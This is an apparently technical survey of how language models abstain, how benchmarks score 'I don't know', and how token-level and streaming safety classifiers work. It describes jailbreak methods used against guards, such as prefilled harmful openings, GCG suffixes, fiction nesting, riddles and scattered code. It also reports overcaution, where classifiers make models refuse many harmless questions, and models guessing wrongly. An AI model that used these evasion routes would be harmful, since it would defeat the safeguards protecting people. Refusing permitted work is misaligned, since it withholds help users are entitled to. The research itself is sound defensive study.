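$\Pi$ is a constant that caps the share of the training target given to [IDK]. Suppose $\Pi = 0.5$ and the text continues with "Paris", but the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2 and "Lyon" 0.5. Then $\lambda = 0.5 \times (1 - 0.4) = 0.3$, so the target is 70% on "Paris" and 30% on [IDK]. If "Paris" had been the top choice, $\lambda$ would have been 0. In tests of factual knowledge, the trained models expressed uncertainty in places where they had previously made mistakes, and lost only a little of what they knew. The [IDK] token resembles the spare channel on Chow's character reader, except that it is available at every token. The method also has the wording problem, because the training text has only one continuation at each point. Training therefore pushes the model towards [IDK] equally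 whether its top choice was a good synonym or the wrong city.

### Questions that should get no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline questions that have no good answer. It combines 20 datasets, which include questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing details or outdated information. Among the 20 models tested, larger ones were hardly better at declining than smaller ones. Training models to reason at length before answering made them worse at declining, by 24% on average. They got worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training concentrates on. A carefully written instruction helped but did not solve the problem.

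In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer from documents supplied with the question, as a chatbot does when it searches a company's files. They use "refusal" to mean abstention. They began with 100 questions that all the leading models they tested could answer from a single document, and another 100 that required several documents. They then had language models damage the material in 176 ways, for example by making two passages give different figures for a company's revenue. Some changes were slight enough that a competent model should still answer. For the rest, the model should abstain and give a code for the reason.

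Claude 4 Sonnet did best of more than 30 models on single-document questions, declining with the correct reason 73.0% of the time. With several documents, it did so 36.1% of the time, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, 47.4%. These scores understate how often models abstained, because a model that declined for the wrong reason got no credit. GPT-4o, for example, answered only 4.3% of the single-document questions it should have declined, but often misidentified the problem. It also declined more than 60% of those it should have answered, as a system does when its threshold is set far too high. Models that answered fewer defective questions generally also abstained unnecessarily more often, the same trade-off that a threshold makes within one model.

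When Muhamed and colleagues also asked for a confidence level, the models gave the maximum in more than 73% of cases, although only 40 to 69% of their responses were right. A threshold is of little use on such scores because it can't separate responses that share the maximum. Longer reasoning barely changed Claude 4 Sonnet's results. The training method mattered for an open 7-billion-parameter model, which declined correctly 3.4 times as often when trained on pairs of better and worse replies as when trained only to imitate good ones.

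These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The benchmarks also measure how well a model recognises defective questions, which Kamath and colleagues found to be a separate skill from abstaining when an answer is likely to be wrong. A model could be excellent at recognising defective questions and still invent a person's birthday, because a question about a birthday isn't defective.

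### Making "I don't know" worth something

Kalai and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how developers score their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can raise a model's score but never lower it, as in a school exam without negative marking, so training for a high score teaches a model to guess.

Their proposal is to state a confidence level $t$ in the question's instructions and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns 1 and an abstention 0. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering has an expected score of

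$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive when $p(1-t) > (1-p)\,t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. An error loses 1 point at $t = 0.5$, 3 points at $t = 0.75$, and 9 points at $t = 0.9$. Ordinary marking is the case $t = 0$, where any guess is worth making.

The proposal is Chow's rule on a different scale. Subtracting 1 from every score and multiplying by $-(1-t)$ gives a penalty of 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an error and $1-t$ for an abstention. If Chow's rejection cost $c$ is set to $1-t$, his rule is to answer when confidence exceeds $1-c = t$. Both rules need accurate confidence estimates. At $t = 0.9$, a model with 95% confidence but 80% accuracy will answer and lose an average of one point per question on the original scale.

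Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that uses one version of this rule. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its index runs from −100 to 100, weights right and wrong answers equally, and does not penalize declining, which is Kalai's rule at $t = 0.5$. At launch, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 54 on revised questions that are slightly harder on average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* specifies that the revised test has 3,000 private questions, which models must answer without tools such as web search.

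Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate". *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The published figures fit dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. The 59% is therefore the share of those questions that GPT-6.2 Astra answered wrongly, not the share of all its answers that were wrong.

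The rates, accuracies and index scores in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) are enough to calculate coverage and selective risk for three other models. The table counts every answer as either right or wrong, and its last three columns give the score per 100 questions under Kalai's rule.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Coverage | Selective risk | Score at $t=0$ | Score at $t=0.5$ | Score at $t=0.9$ |
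|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 83% | 21% | 65 | 48 | about −90 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 63% | 7% | 58 | 54 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 50% | 4% | 48 | 46 | 29 |

The best model depends on how harmful an error would be, and it differs at each threshold. Claude Opus 5.5 answers the most questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon scores best if an error is as bad as a correct answer is good, and Gemini 4 Argon, which declines half the questions, scores best if errors are heavily penalized. However, the models were not told about a penalty of 9, and Claude might well have guessed less if it had been.

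The hallucination rate is a poor guide on its own because it can rise when a model improves. If a model gets six questions out of ten right, gets two wrong and declines two, its rate is two out of four, or 50%. If it then learns the answer to one of the questions it declined, the rate rises to two out of three, even though it gives no more wrong answers. The rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which could reflect more guessing, more knowledge or both. A model that declines every question has a perfect rate of 0%. On one Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined nearly every question.

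### What conformal methods guarantee

Unlike these scores, conformal methods can limit how often a model will be wrong in use. They do this by calibrating a threshold on past examples. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, had a model answer each question several times and judge which answers agreed in meaning. The system abstained if too few agreed. Comparing meaning allows correct answers with different wording, such as "Lyon" and "He died in Lyon", to count as agreement.

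The calibration step needs $n$ questions with known answers. In its simplest form, if $k$ of them get a wrong answer at a given threshold, the method picks the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The added 1 in the numerator counts the next question as a wrong answer. With 999 calibration questions and a limit $\alpha$ of 5%, the threshold may let through up to 49 wrong answers. The probability that the system gives a wrong answer to the next question is then at most 5%, however badly calibrated the model is. This guarantee holds even if the confidence score is useless, but the system then answers fewer questions.

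The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, which is weaker than a limit on selective risk. A system that answers one question in ten can meet a 5% limit with half its answers wrong. The limit also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, whereas Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound holds with a stated probability for the set drawn. It is an average over subjects too, so if 90% of questions are about geography and the rest are medical, a system that gets 2% of the geography questions wrong can get 32% of the medical ones wrong and still meet the 5% limit.

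*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method for replies that are only partly wrong. It splits a reply into separate claims and removes the least certain ones until the rest is likely enough to be entirely correct. The method could guarantee that 80 to 90% of the edited replies were entirely correct while keeping most of the original text. A biography with one false statement in ten would lose a few sentences, some of them true, instead of being withheld altogether.

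Both methods assume that the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. This is slightly weaker than Geifman and El-Yaniv's assumption of independent draws, but both assumptions fail when users move on to subjects missing from the calibration set, or when someone deliberately looks for questions that the system gets wrong. A developer can recalibrate on recent questions, but people first have to establish the correct answers, and by then users may be asking about something else.

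## Does a BERT-style classification token make a text generator safer?

Kamath and colleagues built their question-answering system on BERT, which analyses text but doesn't write it. In 2025, two researchers added a token like BERT's [CLS] to a text generator to classify both the user's request and the generator's reply.

### What [CLS] did in BERT

BERT stores a vector, which is a list of numbers, for every token in a text, and recalculates these vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, a token's new vector combines information from the tokens it "attends to". In BERT, every token attends to every other, including those that come after it. The [CLS] token comes first in every text and stands for no word, so its final vector $C$ can hold information about the text as a whole. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, turned that vector into a label with a small extra layer, the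 classification head, which has one row of weights in a matrix $W$ for each label:

$$p = \text{softmax}(CW^T)$$

Softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In the smaller BERT model, $C$ has 768 entries, so a head with the labels "safe" and "unsafe" would need 1,536 weights. Training on labelled examples adjusted the head and the rest of BERT together.

Any safety benefit from a classification token comes mostly from the labels used to train it. During BERT's pretraining, [CLS] learned only to indicate whether one passage really followed another, and Devlin and colleagues caution that its vector is not a meaningful summary until the model is trained on the task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast classifiers, cites evidence that the vector also leaves out useful information held in other tokens and earlier layers.

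In a text generator, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. Without this restriction, the model could copy the next word during training instead of predicting it. A [CLS] token at the front would therefore attend only to itself, and its vector would be the same for a cake recipe as for a bomb recipe. To classify text in a generator, the token needs either different attention rules or a position after that text.

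### Is refusal already a classification?

The case for bringing back [CLS] is that safety training already teaches a model to classify requests, but does so badly. *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, which Jianwei Li and Jung-Eun Kim of North Carolina State University first released in 2024, proposes that this training teaches a model to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request. If a model can already explain how to commit a crime, the training only has to teach it when to refuse and a few stock phrases for doing so.

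*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* gives evidence that a model's choice between refusing and complying happens in the first few words of its reply. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained chatbot from Meta, began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time. When the researchers made that version begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, because text that opens with an apology like this rarely goes on to give instructions. When they started the safety-trained model's replies with harmful text, its rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

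Ordinary safety training gives a model little practice at recovering from a harmful opening. People who write example replies don't start to explain how to build a bomb and then change their minds. And once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that raters could penalise.

These findings fit Li and Kim's hypothesis but don't prove it, since a habit of apologising would produce much the same results as a weak internal classifier. A model can also give a partial answer instead of refusing or answering in full, and OpenAI's safe-completion training rewards GPT-5 for doing so.

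### How Li and Kim added the token

Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, argue that training dilutes the refusal signal by mixing it with other goals, such as tone and style. Their remedy is a separate signal. They put [CLS] at the start of the input, gave it a head that labels text benign or malicious, and added the head's error to the usual training loss:

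$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$$

The first term penalises the model for giving the correct next token a low probability, and the second penalises the head for giving the correct label a low probability. Li and Kim set $\lambda$ to 0.01 or 0.1 so that classification would not dominate next-token prediction during training. At 0.01, giving the correct label a probability of 0.5 adds only 0.007 to the loss.

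Training had two stages with different attention rules. In the first, Li and Kim continued pretraining Llama-2-7B on Wikipedia, with labels from Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard classifier. [CLS] could attend to the whole passage, but no other token could attend to [CLS], because early words could otherwise have picked up information about later ones through it. In the second stage, they fine-tuned the model on 29,600 requests, half of them harmful, to teach it to refuse the harmful ones with an explanation. [CLS] could now attend only to the request, and the tokens of the reply could attend to [CLS], so its vector could influence what the model wrote.

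The finished system handles a request in four steps:

1. The head classifies the request. If the label is "malicious", the system inserts "Sorry, I cannot fulfill your request because" and the model completes the sentence.
2. If the label is "benign", the model starts its reply. At intervals, the system recomputes [CLS] from the ten most recent tokens and classifies them.
3. If the label changes to "malicious", the system also takes in up to ten tokens after the change, in case a single alarming word caused a false alarm.
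4. If the label stays "malicious" for a set number of checks in a row, at most three, the system inserts the same refusal phrase.

The last step takes advantage of shallow safety training. An apology at the start of a reply steers even a model without safety training away from harmful text, and this system can insert one at any point.

The training does not quite match the task, though. In fine-tuning, [CLS] attended only to requests, but in use it classifies ten-token fragments of replies. The only other text it learned from was Wikipedia, which is not much like a chatbot's reply to someone who wants help with a crime.

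### Results on known attacks

Li and Kim compared their model with three other versions of Llama-2-7B. One had the same fine-tuning without [CLS], another had additional training on pairs of better and worse replies, and the third was Meta's chatbot. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtained a harmful reply. AdvBench, HEx-PHI and HarmBench are sets of harmful requests.

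| Attack | Fine-tuning only | With preference training | Meta's chatbot | With [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, plain request (HEx-PHI) | 3.3% | 4.2% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Attacker starts the reply (AdvBench) | 92.7% | 12.1% | 39.6% | 0.4% |
| Attacker starts the reply (HEx-PHI) | 92.7% | 21.5% | 60.9% | 1.2% |
| Computer-optimised string, GCG (HarmBench) | 41% | 14% | 28% | 0% |
| Request nested in fiction (AdvBench) | 38% | 0% | 36% | 2% |
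| Altered sampling settings (AdvBench) | 89% | 0% | 87% | 0% |

Li and Kim's project page advertises a drop from 93% to below 1%, but that figure compares [CLS] with the weakest alternative. Preference training matched or beat [CLS] in the last two rows. [CLS] helped most clearly when the attacker wrote the start of the reply or used GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a compliant reply likely.

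Much of the first gain did not require a new token. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* proposes training a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. When an attacker supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful reply, the attack succeeded 57.0% of the time against Meta's chatbot, 4.5% after this training and 2.1% with [CLS].

The method also worked on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with weaker safeguards. Harmful requests from AdvBench succeeded 42.3% of the time before training and 0.2% after, while the success rate of requests nested in fiction fell from 82% to 10%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, fell from 7.56 to 7.38 out of 10. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 59.1% to 58.2%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 41.1% to 41.8%. However, the MMLU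 and GSM8K scores are identical to those in an appendix, which Li and Kim measured without [CLS] in the input. These scores indicate that the training did little damage to the model's abilities, but they don't measure how often the safety check interrupts a good answer.

Rechecking after every token would take a lot of computation, so Li and Kim check often at first and then less and less often. This adds less than 0.2 tokens of computation per token of text, or under 100 for a 500-token reply, and it blocked attacks about as well as constant checking. But the checks eventually stop, so harm that begins late in a long reply could go undetected.

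Li and Kim also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Attack success rose when they dropped either the attention rules or the inserted phrase. Removing the Wikipedia stage did little harm, which they attribute to mistakes in Llama Guard's labels. In one example, they forced harmful text into a reply about cooking, then relied on the attention to [CLS] alone. This softened the result at normal strength, but the model refused properly only when they increased the weight on [CLS].

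### What the tests left out

Li and Kim used attacks from earlier research and report none that targeted the [CLS] classifier. For AutoDAN, which rewrites a request until it works, they optimised the prompts against Meta's chatbot and reused them on the other models. As expected, the chatbot did worst. The attack succeeded against it 61.3% of the time, compared with 0.8% for the [CLS] model. They argue that GCG, which adds a fixed string to the request, fails because the system keeps recomputing [CLS], which disrupts the signal from the string. This may well be true of a string designed only to make the model comply. An attacker who knew about the classifier could also search for a string that lowers its harmfulness score, and the system would need to be tested against such strings to support a claim of robustness.

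Li and Kim could not repeat the GCG comparison with the model trained to recover from harmful openings, because they had only one machine with three graphics processors. GCG still succeeded against that model 18 to 19% of the time, so [CLS] had the most room to show an advantage there. The 0% in the table comes from 100 requests. By the calculation that Geifman and El-Yaniv used, with $\delta = 0.05$, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 3%, even if later attacks resemble the ones tested.

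The larger omission is that Li and Kim report no test for over-refusal. They also did not evaluate the helpfulness of their Llama model. A system that refused everything would score 0% in every row of the table. This omission matters in their experiments with nested fiction, where the head's scores hovered around 0.5. When one "malicious" label was enough to trigger a refusal, 2% of attacks succeeded. Requiring three in a row raised this to 6%, and requiring five raised it to 14%. Li and Kim acknowledge that the strictest setting is likely to cause more false alarms, but give no rate, so a developer can't tell which setting to choose.

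The fine-tuning data also gives reason to suspect a high rate. All of its harmful requests came from one collection, and all of its harmless ones came from two others. A classifier can do well on such data by learning to tell the collections apart, without learning much about harm.

### A safety bit that refuses too often

Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) used a similar mix of data in *Safe Transformer* and did measure over-refusal. They inserted a module halfway through the layers of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. As in BERT, the tokens in this module attend to the whole prompt in both directions. The module outputs a "safety bit", which is 1 if the prompt looks safe and 0 if it doesn't.

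To make the bit control the reply, they trained the model on each prompt twice, with a helpful reply when the bit was 1 and a refusal when it was 0. Since the prompt was the same both times, the model had to use the bit to determine which reply to give.

The classifier learned from 18,000 harmless prompts in one collection and 18,000 harmful prompts in another. It separated held-out examples almost perfectly. On XSTest, it led the model to refuse 168 of the 250 harmless questions, including the one about killing a Python process. The original model had answered 237 of the 250.

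An explicit bit makes such a fault easy to locate. When Feng and colleagues set the bit to 1 by hand, the model answered 95.2% of the harmless questions, so the model was responding to the bit correctly and the classifier was setting it wrongly.

The average attack success rate fell from 24.1% to about 2%, and to zero on most tests. But when attackers added a suffix to one set of prompts, about 20% still succeeded, compared with 5.8% for the same model after ordinary fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues attribute this to prompts that differed from the training data. The model's score on GSM8K also dropped from 36.1% to 24.0%, perhaps because the training data contained no mathematics. The model also refuses two-thirds of the harmless questions on XSTest, which makes its low attack success rates much less impressive.

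### Tokens with an adjustable threshold

*Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) puts the classification token at the start of the reply, where it can attend to the whole request under a generator's normal left-to-right attention. In training, every reply began with either [refuse] or [respond]. In use, the system emits [refuse] if its probability exceeds a threshold, and the model usually writes a reply that matches the token. As with a classifier, developers can change the refusal rate by adjusting the threshold, without the retraining that ordinary refusal training would require.

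The tests used Llama-3-8B and five kinds of request that a model should decline, including unsafe, incomplete and unanswerable ones. A separate token for each kind lets the system record whether it declined because a request was dangerous or because it lacked the information to answer. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 for two of the kinds raised their refusal rates by 5 and 8 percentage points, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. With a single token for all kinds, the same threshold raised refusals of harmless requests from 13.3% to 22.8%.

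The tokens improved control much more than safety. The model refused 99.2% of unsafe requests without them and 99.5% with a single refusal token. The training data affected over-refusal more than the tokens did. With a single token, the model refused 32.9% of the harmless test requests, and adding about 1,000 borderline but harmless requests to the training data cut this to 13.3%. Neither Li and Kim nor Feng and colleagues describe including such examples.

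The token's probability is also a poor estimate of how often the model will refuse, so developers have to find a good threshold by experiment. Jain and colleagues assume that users are not malicious, so the method is a tool for tuning a model, not a defence against attackers. The method also does nothing about a reply that becomes harmful after the first token.

Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, address that problem with a token that can appear anywhere in the reply. They picked a random point in each harmful training reply and taught the model to give the red flag token a high probability at the positions leading up to it. The full loss has three parts:

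$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha_1 D_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha_2 D_{\text{after}} + \alpha_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{flag}}$$

The last term trains the flag. The other two measure how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's, in harmless conversations and in the text after a flag. The weights $\alpha$ balance the terms. The model therefore doesn't have to learn a new way of refusing. The company running it reads the flag's probability, hides the token from the user and withholds the reply if the probability passes a threshold. The threshold was 0.001 for two of the models tested and 0.01 for the third. Unlike Li and Kim's fine-tuning, this method trains the flag on harmful replies, which it has to detect.

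On those three small models, the flag or an ordinary refusal stopped nearly all attacks in which the attacker wrote the start of the reply or repeatedly asked for new replies. An attack that altered the model's internal activations succeeded on two of the three. That test is a worst case, because anyone with such access can ignore the flag. Xhonneux and colleagues did not run GCG, saying it could not break an original model such as Llama 3.2.

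Fixing the flag at the start of the reply worked almost as well against most attacks. Letting its position vary helped mainly when an attacker had first fine-tuned the model on harmful examples.

### Does the signal need a new token?

The "safety tokens" in *Any-Depth Alignment* are the assistant header, the formatting tokens that chat models already use to mark the start of each reply. This is also where models learn to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* inserted the header again in the middle of a reply, where it can attend to everything written so far. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the header's internal vector, then distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy. The vector of the last word written gave a weaker signal.

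Even without a probe, the header often stopped a harmful reply. The researchers inserted it every 100 tokens, let the model write up to 20 more and checked for a refusal. They tested Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, on AdvBench requests with 500 tokens of harmful text already in the reply:

| Method | Harmful replies stopped |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4% |
| Training to recover from harmful openings | 58.1% |
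| Header inserted again | 90.8% |
| Header with a linear probe | 100% |

The probe stayed close to 100% with 2,500 tokens of harmful text, whereas the longest harmful opening in Li and Kim's comparison was 40 tokens.

The probe also flagged only 0.4% of the harmless XSTest questions, while Gemma by itself refused 14%. This suggests that a strong safety signal is possible without as many false alarms as in *Safe Transformer*. One likely reason is that the probe's training data included 20,000 harmless conversations and 10,000 harmful ones, sampled at many points in the replies. Like the red flag token, the probe was trained on the kind of text it would have to classify.

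These results weaken the case for [CLS] in particular. The header has two of the advantages that Li and Kim engineered, access to the whole text and a position outside the ordinary words, and it requires no change to the model's weights. A token trained specifically for safety might still do better, but *Any-Depth Alignment* leaves that comparison to future work. Because the system runs the header check at intervals, a user may read part of a harmful reply before the system stops it.

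## How can a classifier judge a text that is still being written?

A guard that checks a chatbot's reply while the user is reading it must repeatedly decide whether the reply may continue, and it can't take back what the user has already seen. The first of the six assumptions, that a classifier makes one decision per input, therefore doesn't hold.

More decisions also mean more chances to be wrong. Suppose a classifier checks after every token of a 500-token reply, and its errors at different tokens are independent. To interrupt at most 0.05% of harmless replies, it must raise a false alarm on no more than about one token in a million. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so real errors cluster and the requirement is less strict, but a threshold that is fine for one decision can still be much too loose for 500.

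### Guards for finished texts

The first widely used guards judged a text only after it was finished. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service, which scores a text for eight categories of content, including violence, hate and self-harm. Their main difficulty was finding examples of such content, since only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled involved self-harm. Labelling random prompts would have wasted nearly all the effort, so they used the current version of the classifier to pick out texts it scored as likely violations or close calls, and people labelled those. This found up to 22 times as many violations as random sampling would have.

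An early version of the classifier labeled the phrase "black women" as hateful. The team countered this with 69,000 artificial sentences that applied the same insults to groups of people and to objects such as blankets, so that neither a mention of a group nor an insult was enough on its own for a "hateful" label. Such matched examples are just as useful for streaming guards.

Meta's *Llama Guard* (2023) gave a language model a list of risk categories and had it classify either a prompt or a reply. It too needs the complete text. A company can hold back each reply until the guard has finished, which makes the user wait, or show the reply at once and risk finding out too late that it was harmful. Running the guard repeatedly on the growing text takes much more computation. If it rereads everything after every 32 tokens, it processes 4,352 tokens to check a 512-token reply.

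### Anthropic's first streaming guard

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one classifier that reads the prompt before Claude answers and another that reads the answer as Claude writes it. The "constitution" is a plain-English list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The one for chemical weapons permits explanations of household chemicals and restricts advice on purifying controlled ones. A language model without safety training wrote prompts and replies for each item, and the team created more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. When a new danger appears, developers can edit the list and generate new training data without having to search millions of conversations for rare examples, as OpenAI did.

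The output classifier is a language model with an extra layer that produces a probability $p_t$ at every token $t$. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \sum_{t} \text{BCE}(y, p_t)$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting the next token, which keeps the model from drifting too far from what it had already learned. In the second, $y$ is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. BCE stands for binary cross-entropy, which equals $-\ln p_t$ for a harmful reply and $-\ln(1-p_t)$ for a harmless one. The classifier therefore learns to predict from each partial reply whether the complete reply will be harmful.

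The team tested the system on jailbreak attempts aimed at ten chemical-weapons questions, using techniques kept out of the training data. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its ordinary safety training, and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers added. Running the classifiers increased the compute required by 23.7%, and the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype had refused about 44% of Claude's traffic, too many refusals for a commercial product.

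On a sample of prompts from hired attackers, that prototype's output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that the input classifier had let through. The success rate was 14% against safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. A software error made it seem that one attacker had beaten the whole system. The error kept sending text, up to 128 tokens of it, after the classifier had raised a flag, which can't happen when a classifier judges only finished texts.

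### Two replies with the same opening

The training loss has a flaw that only matters for partial texts. Imagine two replies that begin "To synthesise this compound, you would first need". One continues with a licence and a supervised laboratory, the other with a shopping list for a nerve agent. The opening is the same and harmless in both, but in training it counts once as harmful and once as harmless. The average loss on it is

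$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln p - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.5$. More generally, the loss pushes the score on any opening towards the share of training replies with that opening that turn harmful. As a forecast this is well calibrated. As a reason to stop the reply it is poor, because a guard with a threshold below 0.5 would cut off both replies before either had said anything wrong.

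Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to deal with this. They worked with logits, raw scores that the sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts into probabilities, so that a logit of 0 becomes 0.5. The first change was to average the logits $z$ over the latest 16 tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

If one alarming word gets a logit of 9 and the 15 tokens before it get −3, the average is −2.25, a probability of about 10%. Sixteen tokens in a row at 2 give 88%. Averaging therefore prevents a lone spike from triggering a flag while still catching steady evidence. Averaging also causes a short delay. If the logits jump from −3 to 3 when a reply turns harmful, the average doesn't rise above 0 until the ninth harmful token.

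The second change was to weight each position in the loss by how harmful the classifier thinks the text is at that point:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\text{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest scores, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1. The following example uses invented scores for the two replies above at three positions, two in the shared opening and one after they diverge. At the third position the classifier is right about both, and gives the harmful reply a smoothed logit of 3 and the harmless one −3. The table compares two ways of scoring the opening.

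| Probability of harm given to the opening | Ordinary loss, harmful reply | Ordinary loss, harmless reply | Weighted loss, harmful reply | Weighted loss, harmless reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (logit −3) | 2.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 (logit 0) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.68 |

Summed over the two replies, the ordinary loss, averaged over the three positions, is 2.10 when the classifier calls the opening harmless and 0.96 when it hedges, so training favours hedging. The weighted loss is 0.11 and 0.78 respectively, so training favours the correct answer, which is to call the opening harmless. In the harmful reply, the third position carries more than 99% of the weight, so low scores on the opening add almost nothing to the loss. In the harmless reply, hedging gives the two opening positions the highest scores, so they receive nearly all the weight.

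Scoring everything as harmless wouldn't avoid the loss, because the weights always add up to 1. If the classifier gave the harmful reply a logit of −3 at all three positions, each position would get a third of the weight and the loss would be 3.05.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the two changes separately. Each reduced the share of successful attacks, and together they reduced it further. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse. In use, the system replaces the 16-token average with a running average, which mixes each new score into a single stored number. The system therefore doesn't have to keep the last 16 scores for every conversation.

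### From measuring instrument to safeguard

The classifier that Cunningham and colleagues trained this way was a linear probe, which reads the internal activations of the model it guards. Probes began as a research tool. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) studied what each layer of an image classifier had computed by training a separate linear classifier on that layer's activations to predict the image's label. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last.

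Alain and Bengio insisted that a probe must never influence the network it measures. A safety probe also leaves the network's weights unchanged, but its reading can now end the model's reply. Users therefore have a reason to look for wording that keeps the reading low, which nobody had when probe readings were used only for research.

Probes are attractive for safety because they add little computation. The language model computes its activations anyway, so the probe only has to multiply them by a set of weights and add up the results. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate guard takes about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

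They tested their own probe, which read the layers of Claude Sonnet 4, on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about weapons. Every classifier was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe did nearly as well as a guard built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe used all layers, and more succeeded when it used fewer. Claude's final layer is trained to produce the next token, so there is no particular reason for evidence of harm to collect there. Alain and Bengio's results, which might have suggested using the last layer alone, came from probing for the labels that their network's final layer was trained to produce.

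The 1.4% may be too low, because an attack counted as stopped if the classifier raised a flag at any point in the reply, even if most of the harmful text came before the flag.

Google also uses probes, but Kramár and colleagues tested theirs only on prompts and left replies for later work. They still faced a version of the streaming problem, because a prompt to Gemini can run to a million tokens and the harmful request may be one sentence in it. All the probes in the table were trained only on short prompts.

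| How the probe combines its token scores | Attacks missed in long prompts | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest-scoring single tokens | 0% | 82.1% |
| Highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The probes also differ in other ways, but the results follow the expected pattern. Averaging over a long text dilutes the score of a harmful sentence with the scores of the harmless code around it. With a maximum over single tokens, one odd score among a million can decide the result for a long prompt. The ten-token window is a compromise, much like Anthropic's 16-token average. Google chose it after different experiments on a different model, which is decent evidence that short windows are a good idea in general.

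### What the reply means without the question

Anthropic's first output classifier saw only the reply, so attackers learned to ask for replies that made no sense without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a harmless riddle about making "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". Claude's answer reads like poetry, but the clues in the prompt show that it is a recipe for hydrochloric acid. Other attackers got the model to refer to chemicals as food flavourings. An attacker can also hide a question from the input classifier by scattering the question's words across a computer program and asking the model to reassemble and answer it.

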